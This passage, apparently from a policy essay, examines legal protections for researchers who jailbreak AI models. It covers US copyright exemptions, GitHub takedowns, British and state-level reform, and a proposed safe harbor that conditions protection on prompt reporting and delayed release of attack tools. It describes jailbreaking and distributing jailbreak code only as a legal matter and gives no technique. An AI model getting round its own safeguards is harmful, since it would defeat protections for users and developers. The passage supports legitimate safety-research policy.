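The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing all the current exemptions except one on repairing medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue. Several other exemptions use "jailbreaking" in its older sense of removing restrictions from a device, such as a smart television or a router, and do not concern AI safeguards.

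On 28 October 2026, the Office grouped the petitions for new or broader exemptions, and the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Its summary names only Class 8, on software repair, so it is unclear whether any of the others concerns AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, opponents' on 22 February 2027, and replies on 22 March. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so if AI research is not among the ten, its supporters will have to wait for the next round.

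Anyone petitioning for an exemption for this research will have to overcome the Register's earlier conclusion. They would need examples of research that section 1201 itself prevents, not just evidence that companies suspend testers or threaten to sue over their terms. The Copyright Office has already said that ordinary jailbreak prompts don't qualify as an example. Even if the petition succeeded, the ban on tools would remain.

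The people who distribute tools also depend on hosting sites. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any other year since it began publishing figures, though a few very large takedowns may account for this. An AI developer could send GitHub such a claim about jailbreak code, and the researcher who posted it would have a good answer in the Copyright Office's reasoning.

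GitHub has faced less risk of copyright liability since March, when the US Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute. The Court did not decide how the ban on tools applies to hosts. A site that wants to avoid a dispute may still remove the code before considering the researcher's response.

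### Reform in Britain and the American states

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defense for research in the public interest, and the debate there is about adding one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking to create a defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they met certain safeguards. He announced the plan without giving statutory wording.

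Such a defense would help with finding and reporting, and "sharing" could include publication. Its protection for publishing would depend on whether it covered only unauthorized access or also the separate offense of supplying articles for computer crime. If it covered only access, a researcher acquitted of breaking into a system could still be charged for posting the script. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability", since an ordinary chatbot user may not have committed the access offense at all.

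*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbor for researchers in any of the ten US state bills it reviewed. The review focused on people who use an AI model to test other systems, for example by sorting through scan results, but the bills don't protect people who jailbreak the model either. The bills do not prohibit publishing a jailbreak, but disclose.io infers that they may hinder security research indirectly by giving developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests.

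Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack as a model for other states because it excludes tests that a system's owner has approved. But the developer may still refuse the tester's requests or close the tester's account. A safe harbor would forbid the developer to treat an approved test as misuse, and none of the states has adopted one.

The table compares the protections. "Not addressed" means that the policy, or the available description of it, neither permits nor forbids the act.

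| Protection | Finding | Reporting | Publishing | Distributing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Yes, for security flaws | Yes | Yes, if mainly to promote safety | Not addressed |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes, on the adopter's own systems | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Yes, for flaws in its own systems | Yes | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Not addressed |
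| Section 1201 research exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes, if mainly to promote security | No |
| Ten state bills | No | No | No | No |

The EU Code of Practice goes further by limiting how long a company can delay publication, but only for the independent evaluators the Code covers.

### Would bad actors claim good faith?

The main argument against broad protection is that criminals would use it too. If a developer caught a fraudster jailbreaking its model, the fraudster could claim to be a researcher, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. This false claim would be more useful under a broader safe harbor, and most useful under one that covered distributing tools.

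Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do instead of who they are. Under their proposal, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its published rules, and would waive its terms of service for that research. To keep that protection, researchers would have to stay within the agreed scope, report the flaw promptly, respect privacy and avoid damaging systems. If challenged in court, they would have to justify their conduct. The proposal covers only civil claims by the company, so it would not stop a criminal prosecution.

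The proposal also requires researchers to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed time after reporting it, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would break the law. This makes the proposal more useful to someone who wants to publish than HackerOne's description of its safe harbor. It does not separately specify whether "details" may include working attack code.

The duty to report first is a good safeguard against false claims. Reporting is a small burden for an honest researcher, but a criminal who wants to use or sell a jailbreak has a strong reason to hide it from the developer. A malicious person could still report the jailbreak, wait 90 days and then publish it, but by then the developer would have had time to block it. The safeguard is much weaker for open-weight models because downloaded copies stay vulnerable.

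Judging conduct afterwards works well enough for lawsuits, since a court can take its time and still award damages, but it works less well for decisions about suspending accounts. If a company had to keep an account open whenever its user claimed to be a researcher, a criminal could make that claim and keep extracting dangerous answers while the company investigated.

Longpre and colleagues therefore propose protecting researchers' accounts through either advance review or a proper appeals process. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers, give them access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already shared social media data with academics this way, through the University of Michigan. A company that wanted to keep control of access could instead explain its suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Longpre and colleagues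 concede that advance review could be severely limited if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. It would also do little for hobbyists, who have no institution to approve them.

Releasing a tool creates a harder problem than lawsuits or accounts. A court may decide a year later that the publisher acted recklessly and did not qualify for protection, but by then anyone could have copied the code. Conditions on attack tools therefore have to apply before release. The safe harbor could require publishers to first report the jailbreak to every developer known to be affected and wait for the agreed period. For tools that still unlock serious help with weapons, it could protect written findings and private sharing with vetted testers, but not public release of the code.

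Some researchers would object that this gives companies a veto over code, and a company could exaggerate the danger to keep an embarrassing tool offline. An outside reviewer would have to decide which tools are excluded. Otherwise, companies would regain much of the "sole discretion" that safe harbors are supposed to remove.
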